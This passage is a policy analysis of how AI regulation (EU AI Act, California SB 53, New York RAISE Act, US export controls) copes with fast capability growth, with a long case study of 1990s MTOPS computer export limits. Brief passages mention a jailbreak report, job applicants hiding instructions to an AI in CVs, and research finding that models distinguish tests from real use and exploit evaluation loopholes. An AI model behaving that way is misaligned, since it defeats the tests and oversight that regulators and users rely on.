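Critics objected to nearly every part of the procedure. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, describes the controls as "unprecedented". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because there was no formal testing and no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous to release. A report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting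 round a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the decision. The article adds that the government was already in conflict with Anthropic, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it was acting on a safety concern or punishing a company it disliked. A published test would have made its motive easier to judge.

The order was also blunt, since US citizens were in theory still free to use the models but lost access along with everyone else. In late June, Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, joked in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that he had to write his newsletter without the world's most powerful AI. The order may have achieved little because, as *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) points out, similar capabilities remained available elsewhere. Its clearest benefit is the additional safeguards, but without published criteria it is hard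 to know how much they reduced the risk.

The government has since moved towards a more regular system, but not a much more open one. By October, it was running what *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls a de facto licensing system for AI models. It had not published the framework, and it was unclear which models were covered or who could see the rules. The AI Act took more than three years to write, but anyone could read the drafts and argue about them.

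In the two fast cases, the EU postponed existing duties and the US told one company to stop. Neither case shows that governments can write detailed rules for AI quickly. Telling thousands of companies how to build a safe product takes longer because someone first has to work out how to build one.

### Do experts think governments can keep up?

Ojanen and colleagues asked European policymakers, academics, think-tank staff and a few people from industry whether AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Of the 22 who answered, 18 thought this likely or very likely, and the other four were neutral. The survey was a Policy Delphi, which runs over several rounds and is designed to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them instead of forcing a consensus.

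The sample is small. Only about one in nine of the 203 people invited took part in that round, and only two of the participants worked in industry. They answered in mid-2024, before METR published its first doubling time, so they weren't reacting to the figures behind 16× and 64×. The wait for standards and the faster progress since then would probably have made them more pessimistic.

They were much less sure about the AI Act. When asked whether its risk-based approach would hold up as general-purpose AI improved, 34% thought it was likely, 24% thought it was unlikely, and the rest were neutral. One respondent noted that the Act includes ways to amend it, but that the EU had been slow to update its laws.

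In the second round, 18 experts rated what would matter most for keeping the rules up to date. Enough money and staff for enforcement came first, with 84% calling it important. Updating the Act through secondary legislation, which the Commission can adopt without reopening the whole law, came second at 78%. A technology-neutral definition of AI got 61%, and writing standards with industry got 55%. The experts therefore gave more weight to what the authorities do after the law is written than to its original wording.

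## What happened when an earlier rule set a number for a doubling technology?

In the 1990s, American companies needed a government licence to sell computers above a certain speed to countries such as China and Russia. Computers kept getting faster, so the government raised the limit seven times between 1993 and 2002, to almost a thousand times its original level. Even so, the limit fell behind ordinary computers, its unit stopped reflecting how much computing power a buyer could get, and the procedure for changing the limit was too slow.

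### The aim, the unit and the country tiers

The government wanted to keep fast computers away from foreign weapons designers and codebreakers without losing sales to banks and airlines. In a report for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out that simulating a nuclear explosion takes not only a fast computer but also data from real tests, which few countries have. But a country with the data can use a fast computer to run fewer tests and hide its progress.

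From 1991, the Commerce Department measured computer speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers calculated this theoretical speed from a computer's design, mainly how fast its processors ran, instead of timing the computer on a real problem. In 1992, any computer above 195 MTOPS needed a licence.

In January 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) sorted every country into one of four tiers:

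- **Tier 1** (including Western Europe, Japan and Canada): no limit.
- **Tier 2** (including South Korea, Poland and much of Latin America): a licence above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3** (including China, Russia, India and Israel): a licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and above 2,000 for military ones.
- **Tier 4** (including Iran, Iraq and North Korea): almost no sales at all.

The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, expected 7,000-MTOPS computers to be widely available within two years, and chose limits meant to last 18 to 24 months. But the 7,000-MTOPS limit stayed in place for 42 months.

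### Congress adds a waiting period

The 1996 rules left exporters to work out whether a buyer was civilian or military. Several computers then went without a licence to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military buyer, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999). (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, then called the General Accounting Office.)

Congress responded in November 1997 with a law requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. If any of several government departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise this notification level only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. In October 2000, Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

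The table shows the levels for Tier 3. The dates come mainly from government rules, such as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), and from *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of the Commerce Department's report on export controls.

| Increase announced | Licence level for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | In the rules from | Notification level (MTOPS) | In effect from |
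|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | January 1996 | none yet | – |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | August 1999 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | March 2000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | October 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

Under the 180-day wait, notification levels were out of date almost as soon as they took effect. The 12,500 level took effect on 14 August 2000, and 16 days later the president announced that it would rise to 28,000. The 28,000 level lasted about three weeks before the 85,000 level replaced it.

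Meanwhile, ordinary business computers passed the limit. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, more than the 1996 limit for an entire military computer. The industry expected a 6,100-MTOPS chip that autumn, and a server with four of them would reach about 24,000. Until late February 2001, a company selling such a server to a Tier 3 country had to notify the government and wait, even though the server was well below the licence level.

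Ten days was a long wait for companies that could build these servers within days of an order. At a May 2000 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Export Control Implementation Issues with Respect to High-Performance Computers* (2000), industry representative Dan Hoydysh added that American sellers needed a certificate from the Chinese government, which took two to six weeks. He wanted Congress to cut its review of new levels to 30 days.

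GAO's witness, Harold Johnson, thought 30 days was too short. GAO had already spent about eight weeks checking whether the latest increase was justified and needed another four to six, although he said faster access to information would help. Congress eventually chose 60 days, which suited the computer market better but was less time than GAO needed for that review.

### How fast the number rose

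The rise from 195 to 190,000 MTOPS is 9.9 doublings, or one every ten months over the roughly eight years that GAO counts. The civilian limit for Tier 3 rose more slowly, from 7,000 in January 1996 to 190,000 in March 2002, doubling every 15 months on average. But it didn't change until August 1999, and then doubled about every six and a half months.

Computer chips improved more slowly than this. The best mass-market chip of August 2000 reached up to 4,000 MTOPS, and McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000. The two top figures imply a doubling time of about two and a half years, compared with two years under Moore's law, the usual rule of thumb for chips.

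The limit rose faster partly because officials changed their idea of an ordinary computer. They based the 28,000 MTOPS limit on an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS, and the 190,000 MTOPS limit on a 32-processor server. The server was about 7.3 times as powerful. A factor of four came from more processors, and only about 1.8 from faster ones.

They also relied on forecasts from the companies that wanted a higher limit. For the 2002 increase, the president's report named ten companies that would soon make 32-processor servers with Intel's new Itanium chip. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of them was making such a server by May, and that some of the others had no plans to. The limit, which had lagged the market in the late 1990s, was now well ahead of it, and the government never raised it again in MTOPS.

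A more basic problem was that the government raised the limit as fast computers became common, even though those computers remained just as useful for weapons. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter jet, on a 958-MTOPS supercomputer. In 2001, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's weapons designers. A year later, the limit for China reached 190,000 MTOPS. By then, computers at or below that level could meet 98% of the US military's computing needs.

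No single limit could have solved this problem, because a limit of 10,000 MTOPS would have forced the government to police ordinary office servers, while the 190,000 limit let through most of what a weapons designer might want. GAO criticised successive administrations for choosing limits based on what they could control, without the legally required assessment of military uses.

### How clusters made the unit obsolete

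A buyer who couldn't get one fast computer could link many slower ones into a cluster. The parts were on open sale and each computer was below the limit, so nobody needed a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters could reach about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time. Linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost. GAO concluded that the whole export control system was "ineffective".

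Raising the limit to 70,000 would have removed the inconsistency only until someone built a bigger cluster. MTOPS rated a single machine, but the computing power available to a buyer increasingly depended on how many machines they could connect and how well. Officials also couldn't add up the ratings of the machines in a cluster, because the total ignored the time the computers spent passing data to each other.

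MTOPS was also becoming a worse measure of single machines, because it left out factors such as how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory. At a meeting in December 1997, experts from government, industry and universities still found it usable for a single processor, but warned that a system's rating could differ from its real performance by a factor of two. They recommended reviewing any such measure every two years. By 2000, government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was no longer valid.

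Replacing the unit, MTOPS, took more than five years. Congress had written both the number and the unit into the 1997 law, but had given the president explicit power to change only the number. In 2002, the Commerce Department told GAO that dropping MTOPS would take a change in the law. Other countries were involved too, because the US coordinated its controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, then a group of 33 countries. The group agreed on a new unit in December 2005, and the president reported the change to Congress in February 2006. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) put the new unit into effect that April.

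The new unit, the weighted teraflop, counts the high-precision additions and multiplications that scientific computing relies on. It was easier to calculate and better at separating specialised supercomputers from business machines, but buyers could still build clusters out of uncontrolled parts.

### Did the controls buy time or information?

Supporters argued that the controls could hinder buyers even if some sales got through. At the Senate hearing, Gary Milhollin, who ran a research group on nuclear arms control, compared them with the export controls of the Cold War. He said Soviet buyers could usually get a machine if they wanted it enough, but often without manuals, training or spare parts, so it was junk six months later. Senator Fred Thompson, who chaired the hearing, argued that denying technical support could slow a weapons programme in the same way. Hoydysh, who was there to ask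 for looser controls, agreed.

This argument also applies to clusters, which are harder to run than to build. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 concluded that a cluster didn't match a stand-alone high-performance computer, and some problems can't easily be split between machines. GAO used this analysis in 2002 to argue that the higher limit would give countries computers they had struggled to build themselves. In 2000, however, GAO had treated clusters as proof that the controls didn't work. The two positions are compatible if clusters made the controls ineffective for many uses but not for the most demanding ones.

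The 1996 rules were also meant to track computer sales worldwide, and exporters had to record the buyer and intended use of each computer above 2,000 MTOPS. The government made poor use of this information. In January 2002 it still had about 700 inspections to do in China, some of them for computers that were no longer fast enough to be controlled. Even when inspectors found a computer where it should be, they couldn't easily tell how it was being used.

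In the 2001 financial year, the Commerce Department approved 32 export licences for computers and refused one. It returned another 39 applications without a decision, usually because the sale didn't need a licence. The single refusal might mean that the controls deterred suspicious buyers from applying, or that the controls had little effect. By August 2002, the Defense Department still hadn't completed the legally required studies of how computer exports affected national security, so it is hard to estimate how much time the controls gained.

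### Two ways AI is different

AI has no agreed unit of capability. MTOPS had serious flaws, but a manufacturer could calculate it from a design before selling any computers, and two manufacturers with the same design would get the same answer. METR can estimate a model's time horizon only by testing the finished model, and the result can be very uncertain. A legal limit of 20 hours, for example, would fall well inside METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether that model was above the limit. Lawmakers have mostly used training computation instead, which is easier to calculate but doesn't measure what a model can do.

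AI time horizons are also growing much faster than chip performance did. If chip performance doubles every two years, it grows by about 19% during a 180-day wait. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows 2.8× in that time, and 1.4× even in 60 days. Over the 42 months in which the civilian limit stayed at 7,000 MTOPS, chip performance would grow 3.4× at these rates and the time horizon about 1,500×. Even if the government had kept to its plan to review the limit every 18 to 24 months, the time horizon would grow 23× to 64× between reviews.

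## Which parts of today's AI rules would such growth defeat?

Most of the AI Act's high-risk rules would still work after a 64-fold increase in time horizons. The provisions most at risk either use training computation as a proxy for ability or depend on a person following what an AI system is doing. The table sorts the main provisions by what they depend on. It assumes that the growth factors are correct and that AI improves as fast at the regulated work as at software, which makes it a hard test for the rules.

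| Provision | What it depends on | After 16× growth | After 64× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds (AI Act Article 51, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act) | Computation used in training | Cover models far behind the leaders, miss some capable small ones | The same problems, but larger |
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | What a system is for | Clear for specialised products | Often unclear for general agents |
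| Risk management (Article 9) | Risks the provider can foresee | Workable | Workable, with more to foresee |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | A person who can follow the work | Needs checkpoints during long jobs | Needs many more of them |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Tests that resemble the work | Expensive for whole jobs | Impractical for whole jobs |
| Bans (Article 5) and discrimination law | The harm done | Hold | Hold, but violations are harder to prove |

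### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Lawmakers like this measure because developers can estimate it before training starts.

The Omnibus did not change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, as the European Commission's current *Article 51* page shows. The law presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria for that decision, which include the model's size and training data. A much lower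 threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. New York copied this definition in its amendment to the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). That law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both states impose their fullest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

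The largest training runs passed all these thresholds some time ago. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computation used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. Cotra used a slower rate of three- to fourfold a year. The largest run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. The next table uses that figure for August 2026, but it is probably too low, because on Epoch's trend the largest run would have reached about 3×10²⁷ FLOP by then.

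| Growth per year | Growth in 16 months | Growth in 24 months | Largest run in August 2028 | Compared with 10²⁵ | Compared with 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6× (top of Epoch's interval) | 11× | 36× | 1.8×10²⁸ | 1,800× | 180× |
| 5× (Epoch's estimate) | 8.6× | 25× | 1.3×10²⁸ | 1,250× | 125× |
| 4× (bottom of the interval) | 6.3× | 16× | 8×10²⁷ | 800× | 80× |
| 2.5× (growth in AI chip sales) | 3.4× | 6.3× | 3.1×10²⁷ | 310× | 31× |

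The last row allows for a slowdown. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* calculates that training runs will reach about nine months by around 2027, and that extending them further makes little economic sense. Increases in run length have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that the leading companies have been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Once that share stops rising, their computation can grow only as fast as total supply. Even with this slowdown, the largest training run of August 2028 would use hundreds of times as much computation as the EU's threshold.

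The growth matters more for smaller developers. With Grok 4 as the largest run, a model needed 1/50 of the leader's computation to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2026. If Epoch's trend continues, it will need 1/1,250 in August 2028. Epoch counted more than 30 models above the threshold in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ (both 90% intervals).

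Whether this is a failure depends on the threshold's purpose. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the systemic-risk class as the most advanced models at a given time, plus any with an equivalent impact. A model trained with a thousandth of the leading model's computation hardly fits the first part of that description. But if the aim is to catch any model that could do serious damage, a 10²⁵ FLOP model from 2028 deserves at least as much attention as one from 2024, because better training methods will have made it more capable. California's legislature wanted to spare companies behind the frontier, yet it found that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

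### How ability comes apart from training compute

The thresholds also miss models that get their abilities in other ways. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains in mathematics, software and science when a model uses more computation while it runs, as reasoning models do. None of the three laws counts that computation towards the threshold, so a model trained with 9×10²⁵ FLOP stays below California's threshold however much computation it uses for each answer.

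Distillation lets a developer build a capable model more cheaply by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability without repeating its training. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the version signed in December 2025, which also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. The amended law has a definition that matches California's but no such clause, so New York lost its main protection against distilled models. Under the AI Act, the computation used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the threshold, but producing those outputs usually takes far less computation than training the large model did. Distillation therefore weakens compute thresholds much as clusters of ordinary computers weakened the MTOPS limits.

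Ordinary progress in training methods has the same effect more slowly. Suppose the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two thirds each year. About 18 months after Grok 4's release, almost exactly when New York's law takes effect, an equally able model would need 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of what Grok 4 used. The computation needed would fall to the EU's threshold about three and a half years after the release, in early 2029.

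LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) lists efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning as threats to the EU's threshold. Reinforcement learning is the easiest of the three to address, because a law can count it toward its threshold, as both state laws do.

In the EU, Article 51(1) applies the same duties to any model that tests show to have high-impact capabilities, whatever its training computation. The law can therefore cover a capable small model, but only if someone notices it and proves what it can do. California's and New York's definitions of a frontier model include no such alternative. New York also replaced its compute-based test for large developers with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Revenue is easy to check, but a small company with a dangerous model escapes the fullest duties until its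 revenue reaches the threshold.

### High-risk uses

Annex III lists uses of AI, such as selecting job applicants (point 4), assessing people's creditworthiness (point 5) or scoring students' work (point 3). These categories go out of date slowly because each is based on how the use affects people, such as by their being refused a job or a loan.

Some entries already cover more capable systems. Point 3 covers AI that evaluates what students have learned, including when the results steer their further learning. An AI tutor that teaches a whole course and adjusts it daily would still be covered after 64× growth.

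General agents, which plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, are harder to classify. Annex III covers systems "intended to be used" for the listed purposes, and the provider decides what its system is intended for. The intended purpose of a CV sorter is easy to identify. But an employer might ask a general office agent to cut the cost of a support team, and the agent might respond by ranking the staff for dismissal. That use is on the list, although neither the agent's maker nor the employer chose it in advance.

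Longer horizons make such cases more common. When an agent can manage only an hour of work, a person has to assign each step, and an instruction to rank 50 employees is plainly a high-risk use. At a 256-hour horizon, one instruction can cover hiring, pay and dismissal, and the high-risk step may appear only in the agent's logs.

Article 25 deals with part of this problem. A company that turns a general system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The Omnibus requires the original maker to help with documentation, known weaknesses and technical access, but the European Parliament and Council exempted makers that clearly specify that their systems are not to be changed into high-risk ones. An agent's maker can therefore exempt itself with one sentence in its terms of use, and an employer that ignores that sentence must document a system it didn't build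 and may not be able to inspect. The separate rules on general-purpose models entitle companies that build on a model to some information about it, which helps but doesn't replace access for testing.

Another weak point is the exemption in Article 6(3). A system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a preparatory task. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. "Preparatory" accurately describes software that puts files in order. An agent that spends the equivalent of a month investigating a loan applicant could also be called preparatory, but it would leave the loan officer little to decide. To show that the label was wrong, a regulator would have to look at how people use the agent's work.

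The Omnibus mentions agentic AI once, in Annex XIV, which gives it a code under "other emerging AI technologies". The code is for classifying the outside bodies that assess AI systems. Hiring, credit and education systems don't need an outside assessment under the Act, so the code makes no practical difference to them.

### A hiring system in August 2026 and December 2027

The duties on how companies build and use high-risk systems are more exposed, as a hypothetical recruitment product illustrates. The August 2026 version runs on a model with a 16-hour horizon. An employer gives it 400 applications for one job, it scores them, and a recruiter checks the scores the same day. The December 2027 version has a 256-hour horizon, and the employer asks it to fill ten posts. It writes and places the adverts, scores the applications, interviews candidates in writing, contacts referees and ranks the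 finalists. This would take a recruiter about six weeks. The AI may need only days, and nobody checks its work until the ranking arrives.

The difficulty in meeting the duties below comes from the provider's choice to use the improvement for longer jobs with fewer checks. If it had kept to scoring applications, a 16-fold longer horizon would have raised the success rate on a job the old version completed half the time to between 84% and 94%, and most of these duties would have become easier to meet.

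#### Risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to look for foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including risks from misuse, and to test the system against metrics chosen in advance. For the 2026 version, the risks would include biased scores and applicants who hide instructions to the AI in their CVs. The 2027 version would add adverts that reach mostly young men, interview questions about pregnancy, and promises of a salary that the employer never approved.

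The duty in Article 9 does not depend on the task being short, so it makes as much sense for the new version as for the old one. Complying takes more work, because the agent chooses some of its own methods and the provider has to anticipate those choices as well as errors.

#### Accuracy

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions. Accuracy has a fairly clear meaning for one set of scores, but small errors can add up over a long job.

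Suppose each round of selection keeps 99% of the suitable candidates from one group and 98% from another. The gap after one round is only one percentage point. If the agent makes 16 such selections in a row without a check, 85% of the suitable candidates from the first group remain, compared with 72% from the second. A real hiring process would have fewer rounds, and errors in one round are rarely independent of errors in the next, but a provider that tests only single steps would miss harm that builds up across rounds.

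Testing whole jobs takes a lot of time. To estimate a success rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points, the provider needs about 100 trials. If it also wants a recruiter to do each job for comparison, 100 jobs of 256 hours take 25,600 hours, or about 13 working years. At a 1,024-hour horizon, the same number of jobs would take about 51 working years. The provider could use past recruitment rounds instead, but those don't show how the rejected candidates would have performed. It may also take a year to learn whether the people hired performed well, and by then the best AI's horizon would have grown another eightfold.

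Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, which is a further problem for testing before release. A hiring agent that follows the rules in a test might therefore behave differently with real applicants. The accuracy duty still has a purpose in December 2027, but a single percentage in the instructions would no longer serve that purpose.

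#### Human oversight

Article 14 asks the most of the people using the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things that the provider must enable the people overseeing it to do, as far as is appropriate:

| Article 14(4) | August 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Compare scores with a sample of CVs | Follow thousands of actions across six weeks' worth of work |
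| (b) Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it | Possible, since errors are fairly common | Harder, since visible errors are rare |
| (c) Interpret its output correctly | Look at what raised or lowered a score | Often relies on the agent's own account of its work |
| (d) Disregard or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the list | Possible on paper, but the applicant may have taken another job |
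| (e) Stop it safely | Stop scoring | Stop, then deal with open interviews and promises to candidates |

Every item still makes sense as a goal, but monitoring takes much longer. If checking a task takes a twentieth of the time it takes to do it, a recruiter needs 48 minutes to check a 16-hour task and almost 13 hours to check a 256-hour one. A 1,024-hour task would need 51 hours of checking, more than a full working week. That gives an employer who bought the agent to save time a reason to skim the work.

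Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that human overseers can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. This is the clause where better AI could make oversight worse. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, cites research by Mosier and Skitka on automation. Accurate systems earn people's trust, and people who trust a system are less likely to notice when it fails. A manual can warn overseers about this, but keeping them aware of it is harder.

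However, results can improve even when oversight gets worse. Suppose the old system makes 20 mistakes in 100 rankings and a recruiter catches 16 of them, so four get through. If the new system makes two mistakes and the recruiter catches neither, only two get through, even though the human check has become worthless. This is a good argument for relaxing supervision of the old job, but a weaker one for a six-week job, where one uncaught mistake can affect every candidate for ten posts.

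Article 14(3) offers a solution, because it requires oversight to match the system's risks and "level of autonomy". A regulator could reasonably read this as requiring the 2027 product to pause for approval before it publishes an advert, rejects a group of applicants or makes an offer. The recruiter would then check decisions as they arise, and the length of the job would matter much less. Article 14(5) already requires something similar for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. That rule would still work after 64× growth. For hiring, the law lets the provider and the employer decide how many checkpoints to include.

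#### Duties on the employer

Article 26 also requires the employer, as the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority, keep the logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Telling applicants is equally easy at either date. The logs become more valuable as the agent does more between checks, because they may be the only way to find out why it dropped a candidate in week two.

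Finding a suitable overseer is harder. A recruiter can judge whether a CV fits a job, but reviewing an agent's six-week campaign is closer to auditing a department. The employer would have to train people for that work, and Article 26 doesn't specify how much time they need.

### Systems already on the market

The 2027 hiring system has to meet these duties from the start only if it reaches the market after they take effect, because Article 111(2) exempts earlier systems until their design changes significantly. The exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model entered the EU market, so a single sale on 1 December 2027 would exempt every identical unit sold later.

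The exemption also covers the organisations that use these systems. An employer could buy such a system in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to assign anyone to oversee it. The bans in Article 5 and other laws still apply.

Other parts of the Act treat older AI more strictly. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, providers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have a 2030 deadline, but those for private companies have no final date.

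The length of the gap therefore matters even where the rules would still work for more capable systems. A well-written duty to let people oversee AI doesn't protect job applicants if the most autonomous hiring system on sale is exempt from it. The new timetable moves the date of the newest exempt hiring system from August 2026 to December 2027, so the most capable exempt system can have a horizon 16 times longer. For products under Annex I, the postponement means the horizon can be eight times longer.

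The exemption also gives a provider with a nearly finished product a reason to release it in November 2027 instead of testing it until January. After the deadline, the provider has a reason to avoid changing the design, even where a redesign would make the system fairer.

How much this matters depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act equates it with a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider didn't plan for in its first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. An exempt system never had such an assessment, so there is no plan to compare the change with. Replacing a 16-hour model with a 256-hour one would probably qualify, particularly if the product then started interviewing people. A series of small monthly updates is harder to classify. At a four-month doubling time, each update would lengthen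 the horizon by only 19%, but 16 of them would produce the same 16× increase.

Fast progress would also push companies to replace exempt systems. A system frozen in December 2027 would be an eighth as capable as the best AI a year later, and customers would ask for something newer. Many products run on another company's model over the internet, and their makers have to switch when that company retires it. The exemption will probably last longest for simple systems that already do their job, such as an old credit-scoring formula. The 16× figure doesn't apply to these systems, but they can still discriminate.

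### Are discrimination and fraud the same at any level of capability?

The growth factors arguably matter much less than this suggests, because discrimination and fraud are the same wrongs whatever technology is involved. EU discrimination law applied before the AI Act and doesn't depend on the December 2027 deadline, and fraud laws also apply now. Legislators could therefore define the wrong without referring to the technology, as supporters of technology-neutral rules recommend.

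SB 53 and the RAISE Act use a compute threshold to decide which models they cover, but they define catastrophic risk by results. One part of the definition covers an AI that acts without meaningful human oversight and does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This wording becomes more useful as AI works longer between checks. But it is narrow, because a single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that cheats 10,000 people out of $1,000 each would take $10 million, which is 1% of the damage threshold.

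The Omnibus's ban on systems that create non-consensual intimate images keeps up with AI progress for a similar reason. Providers of systems that could foreseeably make such images need "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to a recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk enough, so the standard rises as protective techniques improve, without an amendment.

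The argument is strongest for discrimination, because EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason. A rejected applicant doesn't have to prove intent, whereas fraud usually requires an intention to deceive. If an agent misleads a referee on its own initiative while filling ten posts, the employer may not have known and the provider may have forbidden it, so a court may struggle to find a person who committed fraud. The two state laws avoid this difficulty because their test is what the conduct would have been if a human had done it.

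Even for discrimination, a legal right is of little use to someone who can't tell that it was violated. A job applicant sees only their own rejection and not the 16 selections behind it. Logs, bias tests and a duty to tell people about the AI would let the applicant, or a regulator, find the pattern. The Omnibus postponed these AI Act duties, among others, and exempt systems can avoid them.

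## How can lawmakers respond to a fast and uncertain trend?

The Omnibus settled when the AI Act's high-risk rules will start, but people still disagree about whether the EU should have postponed them. Some think the rules should apply early because delay does more harm when AI improves quickly. The Commission and much of industry wanted to wait for standards. Others would leave AI mostly to existing law, or focus on strengthening institutions. Only the case for applying the rules early depends heavily on the growth factor.

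### Start early or wait for standards?

Suppose that AI systems cause one unit of harm a month in August 2026 that the postponed duties would have prevented. If that rate stays constant, the delay until December 2027 costs 16 units. If it doubles every four months, the delay costs

(4 ÷ ln 2) × (16 − 1) ≈ 87 units

and more than half of that falls in the last four months. Starting the rules in August 2027 would then avoid most of the harm. If the rate doubles every seven months, the total is about 39 units.

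The calculation's weak point is its assumption that harm grows as fast as time horizons, which nobody has shown. The harm from an old credit-scoring formula stays constant, so its total is 16. The calculation fits new agents better, since longer jobs give them more chances to do damage before anyone checks.

Most opponents of the delay were mainly defending rights that people should have however quickly AI improves. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, lists the consumer organisation BEUC among the critics. Campaign groups and members of the public also told the Commission that the timetable didn't need to change.

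The case for waiting also holds at any rate of growth, because a company without a standard has to guess what the law requires. The Commission estimated that changing the timetable would save businesses €68 million to €204 million. It didn't prepare a separate impact assessment, which could have weighed those savings against the harm of delay to job applicants or borrowers. SMEunited, which represents small businesses, wanted the rules to start only when standards and official guidance were available. Two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, asked for a full year after that. Fast growth weakens the case for the extra year, because the best AI's horizon would grow another eightfold in that time and the standards might need revising before anyone had to follow them.

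Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, would have governments decide separately for each risk when to act. Safeguards should start now where harm is already documented, as with scams and non-consensual images. Where harm is still uncertain, governments should monitor AI and agree in advance on what would make them act. This avoids setting one date for every risk, but someone still has to decide which risks are well enough documented.

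### Leave it to existing law?

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that lawmakers should do less. Courts can apply existing general rules on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm to chatbots, as they did to earlier inventions. Dickinson sees a pattern going back to the printing press, in which people admire a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws that age badly.

Dickinson gives several reasons for the bad results. Legislators have to guess where the technology is going. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules, so the rules often protect them from competitors. Procedures for changing a rule have also become so burdensome that agencies avoid them and issue informal guidance instead, which is harder for the public to challenge. He accepts that some new laws are sensible but thinks they should be "rare, modest, and general".

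Most of this would also be true of a slow technology. Speed mainly makes the guessing harder. In a small example from the AI Act, the European Commission estimated when it proposed the law that compliance would cost companies at most €10,000, and it has since said that several of its cost estimates may have been too low.

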